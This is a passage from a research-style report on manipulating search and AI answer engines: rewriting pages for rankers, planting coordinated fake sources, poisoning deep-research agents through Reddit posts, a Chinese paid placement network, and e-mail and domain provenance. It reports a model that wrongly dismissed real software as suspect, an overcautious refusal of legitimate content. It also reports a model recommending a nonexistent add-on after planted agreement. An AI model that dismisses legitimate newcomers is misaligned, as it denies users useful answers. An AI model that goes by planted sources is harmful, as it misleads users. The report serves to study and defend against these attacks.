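The last three rows are averages over ten methods of rewriting. Rewriting the main text did slightly more harm than good, partly because it removed words that people search for, as when one rewrite changed "eating" to "alimentary routines". The middle column overstates the damage, because every page began in the top ten and could only stay there or drop out. The loss in retrieval also depends on the retriever. With a retriever that compares meanings instead of words, the rate fell only from 68% to 66%.

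Kim and colleagues got better results by tailoring the edits to each stage, which raised the share of cited pages to 58%. GEO can therefore work, but the gains come largely from titles and headings, which SEO has always targeted. A spammer who wants to appear in AI answers still has to get past the old ranker first, which may be why the Chinese GEO network published on established platforms.

### CHASE: twenty rounds of rewriting

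*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of rewriting to show what happens when publishers keep rewriting their pages, which neither of these tests shows. It used 20 queries from each of the six domains in C-SEO Bench, with five to ten pages per query, and repeated the simulation five times with different random choices. Each round had up to four steps.

1. Rank. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ordered the pages for each query five times, with the pages shuffled each time, and software averaged the positions.
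2. Find the winning features. Software measured 25 features of every page, such as its length, its number of quotations and its similarity to the query. It labelled the top 10% of pages as winners and fitted a formula to tell them from the rest. It then picked the five features with the most weight and used the winners' average for each as a target.
3. Rewrite. Each losing page had about a 29% chance of being chosen. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote the chosen pages to move the five features towards their targets, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing. Winning pages stayed as they were.
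4. Evaluate. At the start and after every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each page from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The ranking in the first step is a proxy for being cited by an answer engine. To check the proxy, the team also had Gemini write answers with citations. Cited pages had ranked above uncited ones about 85% of the time.

Pages were bound to move towards the winning features, because the rewriter had orders to move them. The team wanted to know whether those features remained a guide to quality, so they calculated

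**ρ = rank correlation between a page's closeness to the winners' averages and its quality score**

A ρ of 1 would mean that the pages most similar to the winners were always the best, and a ρ of 0 that similarity did not predict quality.

| Domain | ρ at the start | ρ after 20 rounds | Quality at the start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
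| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debates | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in every domain, by 0.068 on average, as Goodhart's law would predict. Quality hardly fell in most domains, and it rose for retail products. The correlation can fall even when quality doesn't. For example, if good pages tend to have more headings, headings are a clue to quality. Once poor pages add them too, headings become less useful for telling good pages from poor ones, even though the poor pages are no worse than before.

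The winning features were a poor guide to quality from the beginning, though, with an average ρ of only 0.12. The results also fluctuate. In news, ρ was higher after 15 rounds (0.191) than at the start, but it ended at 0.060. And ρ doesn't measure the ranker's mistakes, because it compares quality with five features that can change from round to round, not with Gemini's ranking of the pages. Gemini may have kept ranking the better pages higher.

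The team ran a control in three domains to test whether rewriting alone could explain the fall. The rewriter worked as before, but it targeted random features instead of the winners' features.

| Domain | Change in ρ with the winners' features | Change in ρ with random features |
|---|---|---|
| Retail products | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debates | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

This suggests that optimizing for the ranking caused most of the fall. The retail product evidence is the most convincing, because ρ started at a similar level in both versions (0.110 and 0.096). In debates, ρ started at 0.104 in the main experiment but only 0.009 in the control, which left little correlation to lose. The control also used three repetitions instead of five.

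CHASE stands for "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation", but the pages barely became more alike, and the retail pages became slightly less alike. The results may differ from those of LEMSS because a model in LEMSS could read the winning page and copy its sentences. The rewriter in CHASE received only a few numerical targets, which pages on different products can meet in different ways.

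Repeated rewriting can also introduce errors. Another model audited 3,472 of the rewrites and found invented material in 3.4% of them. A page that never wins is rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. If every rewrite had the same independent risk, about 18% of such pages would pick up at least one invention. The quality scores might not reflect these inventions, because a model that judges a page by reading it can miss a plausible one. Three people who rated 60 of the pages agreed only moderately with the model's scores (correlation 0.58).

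The simulated authors react to the latest ranking and ignore what their rivals might do next. The success of the Mistral model trained in simulated contests suggests that authors who anticipate their rivals could gain more. On the other hand, CHASE gives its simulated authors a clean list of what is winning, while real publishers work from delayed and partial evidence.

### When the ranker changes

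CHASE also keeps the same ranker for all 20 rounds, whereas Google changes its ranker all the time. If engineers noticed after five rounds that headings no longer indicated quality and gave them less weight, pages that had added headings would lose the benefit, and their owners would have to find out what works now. Each change adds to the spammer's replacement costs. It also hurts honest publishers who had adapted to the old ranker, which is one reason researchers in strategic classification try to design rules that account for people's reactions in advance.

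Retraining can also backfire if the ranker learns from pages that publishers have already optimised, much as Xion and Nejdl's retrievers learnt to favour machine text.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *RLRF*, in which Mordo and colleagues trained Mistral on one ranker and tested it on others. One version won 60% of rounds under the ranker it was trained on, but only 27% to 29% under three different ones. Chance was 20%, so changing the ranker removed about four-fifths of its advantage over chance. But a version trained on another ranker, Contriever, won between 44% and 58% of rounds under three rankers that weren't used in its training. What a model learns from some rankers apparently carries over to others, so an engineer can't assume that a new ranker will undo what publishers have learnt.

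Changing the ranker is likely to do even less against authors who copy, because they can see which page is winning without knowing what the ranker rewards. In LEMSS, Mordo and colleagues ran contests under three rankers, one that matched words and two that compared meanings. The choice of ranker made little difference to how much the authors copied or how good their pages were. The two best prompts that Bardas and colleagues found were also among the top three under both rankers they tried.

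None of these experiments changes the ranker partway through a contest, so they can't show how quickly authors recover from such a change. In the product-review study by Bevendorff and colleagues, affiliate links gradually returned between Google's updates, as one would expect if spammers needed a few months to adapt. Models that can test a new edit every day could shorten that time.

The contests also leave out most of what a commercial ranker uses. Their rankers scored only the text, while Google also considers links and the site's reputation, which a spammer doesn't acquire by copying the top page word for word.

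## Planted sources in AI-generated answers

The publishers in CHASE rewrote their own pages to match pages that ranked well. A marketer who wants an AI answer engine to recommend a product can also plant praise for it on other people's sites, so that several of the pages the model reads seem to agree.

This works better when a model reads the results for the user. Someone looking through ten search results may notice that a glowing review comes from a site they have never heard of, or that three reviews use the same phrases. The reader of an AI answer sees the conclusion and a few small links. A planted page therefore doesn't need visitors or a convincing design. The engine has to retrieve it, and the model then has to use it:

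**chance of success = chance that the engine retrieves the planted text × chance that the answer uses it once retrieved**

Most defences against search spam lower the first of these chances, while most of the new experiments measure the second.

### Old spam in new search engines

Conventional spam rarely gets past retrieval. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 spam pages that had reached Google's top 50 results. The sample included 200 pages for each of five techniques: keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirects from trusted sites, and pages that mix copied text with illicit promotions. The team then ran the same queries three times on each of nine AI search engines.

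The engines did not search for 15.7% of the attacks. When they did search, the spam page was missing from the retrieved results 98.2% of the time. When it was retrieved, the final answer omitted it 85.2% of the time. Multiplying the shares that passed each stage (0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148) shows that about 0.22% of attacks put a spam link in an answer.

The retrieval figure probably overstates how well the engines resist spam. An engine that rewords the query and reads only a handful of results would miss most pages from Google's top 50 even if it had no defence against spam. ChatGPT blocked every attack, partly by not running a search for 76% of the queries, many of which contained terms for illegal goods. The team also built 450 websites to test seven strategies aimed at AI search engines. Two of the strategies, tailored to how the engines reword queries and read pages, doubled the success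 rate of a baseline.

### Hidden text, forged authority and false agreement

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how often models recommend a brand after retrieving fabricated search results that promote it. For the test, called SearchGEO, they wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a brand for the attacker to promote in each. Thirteen models answered every question once with real Google results and once under each of six attacks, which makes 308 cases per model. Each attack replaced either the first or the first three of the ten real results with fabricated ones. Another model judged whether the answer recommended the attacker's brand. The success rates cover only the 264 attack cases per model.

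| What the researchers planted | Average success | Success on the most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search snippet that the page itself doesn't support | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One source with forged credentials | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A forged authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

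The overall success rate ranged from 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. For each of the four companies with models of more than one size in the test, the rate was higher on the smaller models. People who use a free or cheap assistant may therefore get worse protection without knowing it.

Hidden instructions almost never worked, apparently because developers have trained models to ignore orders in web pages. False claims contain no orders to ignore, and they worked more often. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded in 2.3% of cases, while false claims hidden in the same places succeeded in 18.2%.

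Planting several sources that agreed with each other worked much better. In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, one planted source succeeded 39% of the time, two succeeded 55% and three 77%. Repeating a single source made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted results up or down the list, although people strongly favour whatever comes first. The follow-up tested only one model, and a vulnerable one, so other models may respond less to extra sources.

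It makes sense to give weight to agreement when the sources are independent. Suppose a shopper thinks an unknown brand has a 20% chance of being good, and an honest reviewer is three times as likely to praise a good brand as a bad one. Three independent rave reviews multiply the odds by 27, which raises the chance to 87%. If the brand's owner wrote all three, they would have appeared whether or not the brand was good, so the chance should stay at 20%. Planted sources fake agreement with text, as link farms did with links. A quality classifier may have no reason to mark that text down, because it could match honest reviews word for word.

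SearchGEO assumes that the attacker's pages already appear in the results, since the first search for each question always returned the planted pages. Kim and colleagues criticise most tests of generative engine optimisation for a similar shortcut. If an attacker's pages appeared in only one search in ten, a success rate of 31.4% would fall to about 3%. Three new pages from unknown sites would seldom take the top three places for a popular question, though they might for an obscure one.

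The success rate also understates the attackers' influence. When the attack with a forged authority failed, the answer still shifted noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15% of cases. Asking a model to check its own work didn't help much. For technology products, the models rated the credibility of their own corrupted answers at an average of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model that didn't know about the attack rated them at 0.30.

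The two most resistant models seem to have succeeded for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and used the other pages to answer. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, and Chen, Ren and colleagues think it relied on what it had learned in training. They then asked both models to recommend "skills", or add-ons, for OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three planted sources agreed on a skill that didn't exist, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in all ten scenarios. This fits their explanation, because a model can learn the leading antivirus brands from its training data, but that data may contain little about a new kind of software.

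Claude never recommended the fake skill. But in eight of ten trials without any attack, it also dismissed OpenClaw or its skills, both of which are real. A model that treats unfamiliar names as suspect will reject legitimate newcomers along with fakes, much as TrustRank gave no trust to sites without incoming links.

The researchers also told three of the weaker models to scrutinise and cross-check their sources. The planted sources' success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. Cross-checking is of limited use if the same person planted the sources the model compares.

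### Research agents and editable pages

An attacker can add text to a page that engines already retrieve instead of trying to get a new page to rank. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that split a question into many searches and write a report with citations. The agents kept returning to the same few pages across these searches, which limited how much the searches could dilute a single planted page. Anyone could add text to some of those pages.

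The team put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Of the addresses the agents retrieved, 17% to 23% led to user-generated content, mostly on Reddit. For at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11 product-comparison questions.

The researchers then intercepted the search results before they reached the agents and added a short sentence promoting something fictitious, such as a restaurant. This left the real web unchanged. The table shows what happened when they altered one page per topic.

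| Agent | Retrieved the planted text | Named the target once retrieved | Named the target overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the product of the other two, and the agents never named a target in a report without first retrieving the planted text. In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of search snippets. The planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but they still named the target in 30% to 53% of the runs where they retrieved that text.

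The attack's success varied by topic. When Co-STORM retrieved the planted text, it named a fictitious brunch restaurant 89% of the time but a fictitious cryptocurrency only 30% of the time. Each figure comes from about ten runs, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. For two topics about supplements, the agents retrieved so few user-generated pages that the attack almost never began.

After the first draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum about supplements said people were already using it to try to manipulate AI answers. Zhang and colleagues followed up with 460 questions adapted from such forums, most of them about substances that American regulators haven't approved for medical use. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 21.5% of the questions and named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

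These rates count any mention of the target, whereas SearchGEO counted only recommendations. The researchers also chose each page after seeing which ones the agent retrieved most, and no moderator had a chance to delete the text. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model, and the SearchGEO results suggest that some newer models would be harder to manipulate. The retrieval rates depend less on the model, so they are more likely to hold for newer ones.

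The obvious defence is to exclude user-generated sites. The paper's abstract states that this degrades the reports, but the measured damage was small. Without those sites, Co-STORM read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers reply that these scores, which a language model assigned, poorly reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is a fair objection, since a report about cancelling a broadband contract could read just as well without the one comment that explains how somebody managed it. A better test would ask people to follow the advice from both versions.

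Commercial products differ in how often they cite sites with user-generated content. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from such sites, while OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4%. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's agent seldom retrieves these pages or reads them and cites something else.

Content filters did badly in the same study. One common filter rejects text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict. The planted sentences were slightly easier to predict than ordinary users' writing, so such a filter would tend to remove the honest comments first. Comparing finished reports didn't work either, because a poisoned report was more similar to its clean version than two clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

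### A paid network in the field

The Chinese network that Tang and colleagues uncovered plants sources as a business. The two articles they bought led them to the first accounts. Every paid article has to name its client, so they searched for the clients those accounts named, found more accounts, and repeated the process. They accepted an account if it had promoted several clients, shared titles with another account promoting the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

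They analysed 1,985 of the accounts and inferred that 466,357 of the articles were paid placements. Some of these inferences are certainly wrong. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title, and the team classified the rest by title format, wording or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels. The rule had accepted five of the seven accounts that a checker considered ordinary. But the search missed about a third of the Bilibili accounts it could in principle have found, so the network may well be larger than the count suggests.

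Among clients that weren't major brands, 96% of placements promoted ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food and exam preparation. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, pornography and other illicit trade. The median Bilibili account had nine followers, which would make it useless for reaching people directly, but it can still publish a page for an assistant to retrieve.

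The team tested whether assistants used the articles by asking nine assistants for recommendations in nine product and service categories that the network targets. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the team could retrieve. The number that came from the network depends on what counts as a network page.

| Level of attribution | Pages included | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Pages by a known network account | 4.5% |
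| Extended | Also likely copies on other sites, matched by title or byline | 7.2% |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% |

The strict figure misses copies on sites the team didn't search, and the broad one includes genuine news and reviews. Both apply only to questions whose answers the network was trying to influence, so they don't mean that a fifth of everything Chinese assistants cite is paid for.

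Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, was by far the most exposed. By the strict measure, 18% of the pages it cited came from network accounts. Baidu owns Baijiahao, one of the three platforms, which supplied 27% of Wenxin's citations. Of the accounts that had published for the clients in question, 13 of 62 on Baijiahao were cited by at least one assistant, compared with only 4 of 391 on Bilibili. Being on a platform that the engine favours apparently mattered far more than having many accounts. The articles benefited from the platform's standing even though no editor had reviewed them.

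### Why account patterns revealed the network

Each article reads like an ordinary buying guide, and nothing in the text shows that 187 other accounts are promoting the same bicycle. Tang and colleagues could see the coordination only by comparing accounts. On Bilibili, accounts promoting a typical small client shared 61.5% of their active weeks with another account promoting it, compared with the 29.4% expected from random timing. When one account posted about a client, another typically followed within about 24 hours. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms published the same titles a median of 32 minutes apart.

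This is partly circular, because posting on the same day was one of the criteria for listing an account. The researchers repeated the analysis without the accounts that qualified only that way. For 101 of 174 clients, the timing was still closer than chance would explain.

Titles were much easier to change. Many of the network's accounts moved away from ranked lists after the March 2026 broadcast, but the bicycle brand's campaign kept using them. From March to August, 87 of its 118 placements were rankings. Then in early September, 71 of 80 took other forms. Many were "corrections" that called existing rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's supposed real position. The new titles came from accounts that were already promoting the brand. A quality classifier that rewarded scepticism might even have scored the new articles higher.

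The change came at about the time a Chinese regulator called GEO marketing a form of data poisoning, though nobody has shown that one caused the other. The accounts' timing could also change, since a vendor that learnt platforms were looking for bursts could easily spread its posts over several weeks. Hiding that the same accounts serve many unrelated clients would be harder, because the vendor would need far more accounts to give each client its own.

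### Being named is not the same as being influenced

The vendor's clients want assistants to name them. In a second test, Tang and colleagues asked eight assistants questions about 14 clients' categories. The answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. Those rates alone are not enough to conclude that paid articles had made obscure brands almost as visible as famous ones.

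But nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients anyway. Some of the clients have genuine coverage, and a company that can afford a long campaign may already be fairly well known. Finding out would require comparing them with similar brands that hadn't bought articles, or with the same brands before they started, rather than with category leaders. Clients with more placements also weren't named more often. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food.

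In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that mentioned it, and 15% of the time otherwise. This doesn't settle the question either, since an assistant that was going to recommend a brand anyway would probably cite pages about it.

Tracing an unusual claim gives better evidence, because an assistant is unlikely to have invented the same odd phrase by itself. The bicycle campaign describes the market as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers, and 51 of the 98 references behind them had the brand or the phrase in their titles. But a motoring site outside the network had published much of the same text, so the researchers couldn't establish which page came first.

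The assistants didn't repeat every planted claim. Google's AI Overviews named a different king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When the team asked whether a stock-advice firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty, although the network had published articles defending the firm. Planted articles may be most effective where no official record or independent reporting contradicts them.

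### Lists that rank their own publisher first

Many companies publish a "best software" list on their own site without using a vendor, and rank themselves first. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray tracked 100 questions about business software between April and June 2026. Google's AI Overviews cited such lists 323 times and left the publisher out of the recommendations in 224 of those cases (69%). Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Ray later found AI Overviews leaving out the publisher in 83% of cases and citing these lists 38% less often.

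Ray has a commercial interest in the subject. She founded a search consultancy, is a vice-president for SEO and AI search at another company, and has spent much of 2026 working with businesses that Google had demoted. A warning that a popular tactic has become dangerous is good for that kind of work. Her counts are still useful because they separate being cited from being recommended, which marketers often confuse. She cites a Pew study in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries on only 1% of visits, so a company gains little from a citation if the answer recommends somebody else.

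Ray suggests that these lists may even act as votes for the rivals they mention, but her data doesn't establish this. The recommended products were mostly well-known ones such as Asana and Zendesk, which Google would probably have recommended anyway. The data also doesn't show that the lists failed, because Google recommended the publisher in the other 31% of cases and might have left some of those companies out without their lists. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar companies with and without such lists.

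Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, which covers 232,000 citations, found no sign in March 2026 that AI search engines were actively filtering these lists. They made up about 4% of the relevant citations on ChatGPT and 10% to 11% on Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. Peec AI sells tools for tracking visibility in AI search, so it has its own stake in the market. Its result doesn't contradict Ray's, because an engine can keep citing a list while ignoring the publisher's opinion of itself.

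People in the trade also disagree about whether Google has punished the lists in ordinary search. From about 20 January 2026, dozens of sites that relied on them began to lose traffic, and Ray has examined more than 40. The marketing agency Grow and Convert says evidence from dozens of its clients suggests that her interpretation is wrong, but it has clients who publish such lists. Ray acknowledges that most of the affected sites were also mass-producing AI-generated or templated pages, so neither side's client records can isolate the effect of the lists.

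The brands that AI Overviews recommended tended to have far more links and mentions elsewhere on the web. This fits the SearchGEO finding that distinct sources count for more than repetition. The same pattern would also appear if the model simply favored brands that were famous in its training data.

### What Google's spam policy can reach

Google extended its spam policy to AI answers on 15 May 2026 without adding new rules, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get into these answers.

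That threat should work best on a software company with a hundred self-ranking lists, because its own domain is at risk. Someone who plants a comment on Reddit would lose only the comment if Google demoted the thread. Google's site reputation policy doesn't cover such comments, since it explicitly accepts forums and comment sections. Its rules on paid links may not apply either, because a paid sentence can influence an AI answer without containing a link.

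The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is also unclear. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr point out that models favour text that closely matches the user's question, even if its claims are false. Ordinary SEO has always encouraged that kind of match. An engine that penalised only the misleading cases might have to judge whether each claim was true.

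Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, tested a defence that does not involve judging truth or intent. They trained a reranker (a model that reorders retrieved pages) to place an original page above a version of it optimised for AI answers. They also gave the answering model guidelines, drawn from earlier successes and failures, on which sources to rely on. Across seven kinds of optimisation and five models, the average success rate of attacks fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the answers kept about 94% of their use of honest sources.

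This is a much better result than the simpler content filters had, and it held up on kinds of optimisation that weren't in the system's training data. But the attacker in these tests could rewrite only one page per question. The defence checks for signs that somebody has optimised a page, and three plainly written reviews from the same vendor might show none.

Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from a coordinated group as dependent evidence, for example by merging copies and pages with near-identical titles before writing an answer. In the shopper's case, three reviews from one owner would no longer count as three independent reviews. Software can easily merge copies, but only 14% of the network's placements had a near-identical title on another account. To group the rest, an engine would need more information about who published them.

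## Provenance signals: what they prove and how they fail

An answer engine needs evidence from outside the text to determine whether three glowing reviews came from one vendor. Several kinds of provenance signal could supply some of that evidence, but each proves less than people tend to assume.

| What the signal attests | Who issues it | Who checks it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
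| The domain that sent a message | The domain's owner | The receiving mail service | Whether the owner is honest |
| The author | The author or publisher | Often nobody | Whether that person exists, wrote the text or knows the subject |
| The publisher's record | The ranker, from links and past behaviour | The same ranker | Whether the same people still run the site and wrote the new page |
| The tool that made a file | The maker of the camera, editor or AI system | A platform, or a reader with checking software | Whether the content is true or any good |
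| That a person is behind an account | A government, company or group that examines people | The service where the person signs up | Whether that person still controls the account or writes its posts |

An author's name is the easiest provenance signal to fake. The site about eggs credited its articles to an invented author, and forged credentials misled some models in tests of AI answers.

### How e-mail authentication works

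E-mail is the longest-running test of provenance signals. Each message has two return addresses: an envelope address, to which servers return undeliverable mail, and the From line that the reader sees. The original protocol let senders write whatever they liked in both, but three standards now check them.

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the server. The bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains. The receiving service looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks that the sending server is on its list.
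2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks the message. The bank's server computes a short fingerprint of the text and signs it, along with headers such as the From line, using a private key. The receiver fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's records and tests the signature. If anyone has changed the signed parts on the way, the test fails.
3. DMARC, which a group of large mail companies introduced in 2012, connects these checks to what the reader sees. At least one of them must pass for a domain that matches the From line. If neither does, the receiver consults the bank's published policy, which asks it to deliver the message anyway, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

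The last step stops a spammer from passing SPF and DKIM with their own domain while putting the bank's address on the From line. The spammer can still register a similar name, such as the bank's name followed by "support", and pass all three checks.

Legitimate mail can also fail these checks, because a forwarding server isn't on the original sender's SPF list and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature. The signature stays valid on an unchanged copy, so spammers can send themselves one message through a reputable mail service, which signs it, and then send the signed copy to a million other people.

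### Why authentication helped against spam

Spammers adopted email authentication early. In September 2004 the security company MX Logic reported that about 16% of the spam in a sample came from domains with SPF records. A spammer who owns a domain can list its servers in an SPF record as easily as a bank can, so passing an SPF check was never evidence of good intentions.

Email authentication helped mainly by letting providers tie a reputation to a domain. Bradley Taylor of Google described in 2006 how Gmail used SPF and DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM, to establish which domain had sent a message, then scored the domain partly by how often users reported its mail as spam. Without authentication, a spammer could have forged a reputable domain's address to benefit from its score, and the resulting spam reports could have damaged that score.

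Bulk mail earned so little per message that even a cheap domain was a real expense. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues, who had infiltrated a spam botnet, counted 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700 in total, from nearly 350 million pharmacy advertisements. At that rate a $10 domain has to send about 1.3 million messages to pay for itself. If a filter stops accepting mail from the domain after 100,000 messages, the spammer has taken in about 79 cents.

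Gmail and Yahoo made authentication compulsory for bulk senders from February 2024. Anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts now needs SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and must keep users' spam reports below 0.3% of messages. Marketing mail also needs a one-click unsubscribe link. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and that senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024.

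Those figures show that a large mail service can make senders adopt a standard, but not how much spam disappeared, because a spammer who sets up authentication records drops out of the count of unauthenticated mail without sending any less. Before the change, Google had said that Gmail already blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. The limit on spam reports probably matters more than the authentication rule because it penalises senders for their conduct, but Gmail can apply it fairly only if it knows who the sender is.

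The web already has something comparable to DMARC. When a browser makes a secure connection to a newspaper's site, a certificate shows that the pages come from the newspaper's domain. Search engines therefore seldom have trouble determining which domain published a page, but they still have to determine who controls the domain now and whether the people who earned its reputation had anything to do with the page.

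### Google Authorship, 2011–2014

Google tried to attach reputation to writers as well. From June 2011 an author could link an article to a Google profile and link the profile back to the site. Google could then show the author's name and photograph beside the article in its results. The two links proved that whoever controlled the profile and whoever controlled the page agreed about the byline, but not that the named person had written the article.

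Many people in SEO expected authorship to become a ranking signal, and in a 2013 book Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, predicted that results tied to verified profiles would rank higher. But too few writers took part. Eric Enge, an SEO consultant, examined 500 authors at 150 large media sites and found that 70% had not tried to connect their articles to a profile. Others made mistakes in the code.

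Google removed the photographs in June 2014 and ended the programme that August. John Mueller said that readers had found the information less useful than Google hoped, and possibly distracting. The scheme also had the wrong incentives for fighting spam, because marketers had more reason to set up the links than busy reporters did. A ranker that rewarded the links would have demoted a good deal of journalism. Google could hardly enforce the scheme the way Gmail could enforce its sender rules, by refusing anyone who ignored them, because that would have meant dropping most of the world's newspapers.

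### Buying the reputation of an expired domain

When an organisation stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register it. Links from other sites still point there, and a ranker that counts them may rank the buyer's pages as if they were the old owner's. Google's examples are affiliate pages on a former government agency's site and medical products sold at the old address of a medical charity. Search Engine Roundtable notes that Google's March 2024 spam update targeted expired domains, among other things, before the company began enforcing its policy on site reputation.

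In early 2024 Wired reported on a Serbian entrepreneur who had bought the domain of The Hairpin, a women's website that closed in 2018, and filled it with AI-generated articles. The buyer kept some of the original pieces but replaced the women's bylines with men's names. The purchase also came with the links that real writers had earned, and readers who followed them had little reason to notice the change.

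Expired domains can undermine e-mail authentication too. In February 2024 the security company Guardio Labs described a campaign that had taken control of more than 8,000 domains and 13,000 subdomains and was sending about five million messages a day. One subdomain had belonged to a promotion by MSN and Martha Stewart around 2001. MSN's records still pointed it to a separate domain, which had lapsed, and somebody registered that domain in 2022. The new owner could then decide which servers SPF would allow to send mail from the msn.com subdomain. SPF worked as designed, but MSN had not removed the outdated record.

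A ranker could reset a domain's reputation whenever the domain changes owners, but such changes are hard to detect. Public ownership records have hidden most registrants' names since 2018, and a company that owns a domain can be sold without any change to the domain's records. Resets would also penalize honest buyers. Somebody who buys a cookery site and carries on running it deserves to keep its readers. A sudden change of subject combined with a lapse in registration is better evidence of a new owner than either alone, but using it means judging ownership partly by content.

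### Renting space on a trusted site

A spammer can rent part of a domain instead of buying one. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its page and links. The website's own links and record are genuine, but the lender didn't earn them.

Google staff enforce the site reputation policy against such pages by judging whether the host has integrated the content. They look at its design, quality and stated authorship, and at whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google says it would probably act against an unsigned article promoting CBD oil on a business publication's site if the site's menus didn't link to it and the text came from a marketplace. It would be unlikely to act against a newspaper's coupon section, even one run with a commercial partner, if the newspaper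 selected the offers, took responsibility for them and linked to the section from its home page.

These tests are sensible, but a spammer can pass some of them with a language model. Writing a different version of the CBD article for each of 50 publications would cost a few dollars and remove the evidence of duplication. Copying the host's layout isn't hard either. Getting an editor to accept responsibility is harder, because the editor then has something to lose.

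According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), moving penalized pages to another folder on the same domain may count as an attempt to evade the rules and bring wider penalties. An owner who hides the pages from search still has to reply to the notice to get the penalty lifted. The early effect of these penalties could be large. In January 2025, Search Engine Land's *Google sending manual actions for site reputation abuse in Germany* reported that news sites had disappeared from the top results for a set of coupon searches they used to fill.

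### The European Commission's inquiry

On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera was concerned that Google was not treating publishers in a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory manner" (Berry, 2025, *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*). A breach can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat offender.

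Publishers argued that sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships are ordinary ways to pay for journalism, and that one manual penalty could remove such a section from search almost overnight. The Commission worried that publishers would lose income at a hard time for the industry. Google's power is also a concern, because it sells advertising itself and was deciding which of its competitors' commercial arrangements were legitimate.

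Google replied that nobody should be able to pay for a better position in search, and that readers of a rented page think they are dealing with the site they trust. It said smaller publishers supported the policy because rented pages outrank them. It also said a German court had dismissed a similar claim after finding the policy reasonable and consistently applied.

Both arguments have force because a publisher can fairly earn money from a page that ranks higher than it should. A newspaper may sell space to a casino, and its readers can judge the advertisement, but that doesn't mean a search engine should rank the casino higher because of the newspaper's reporting.

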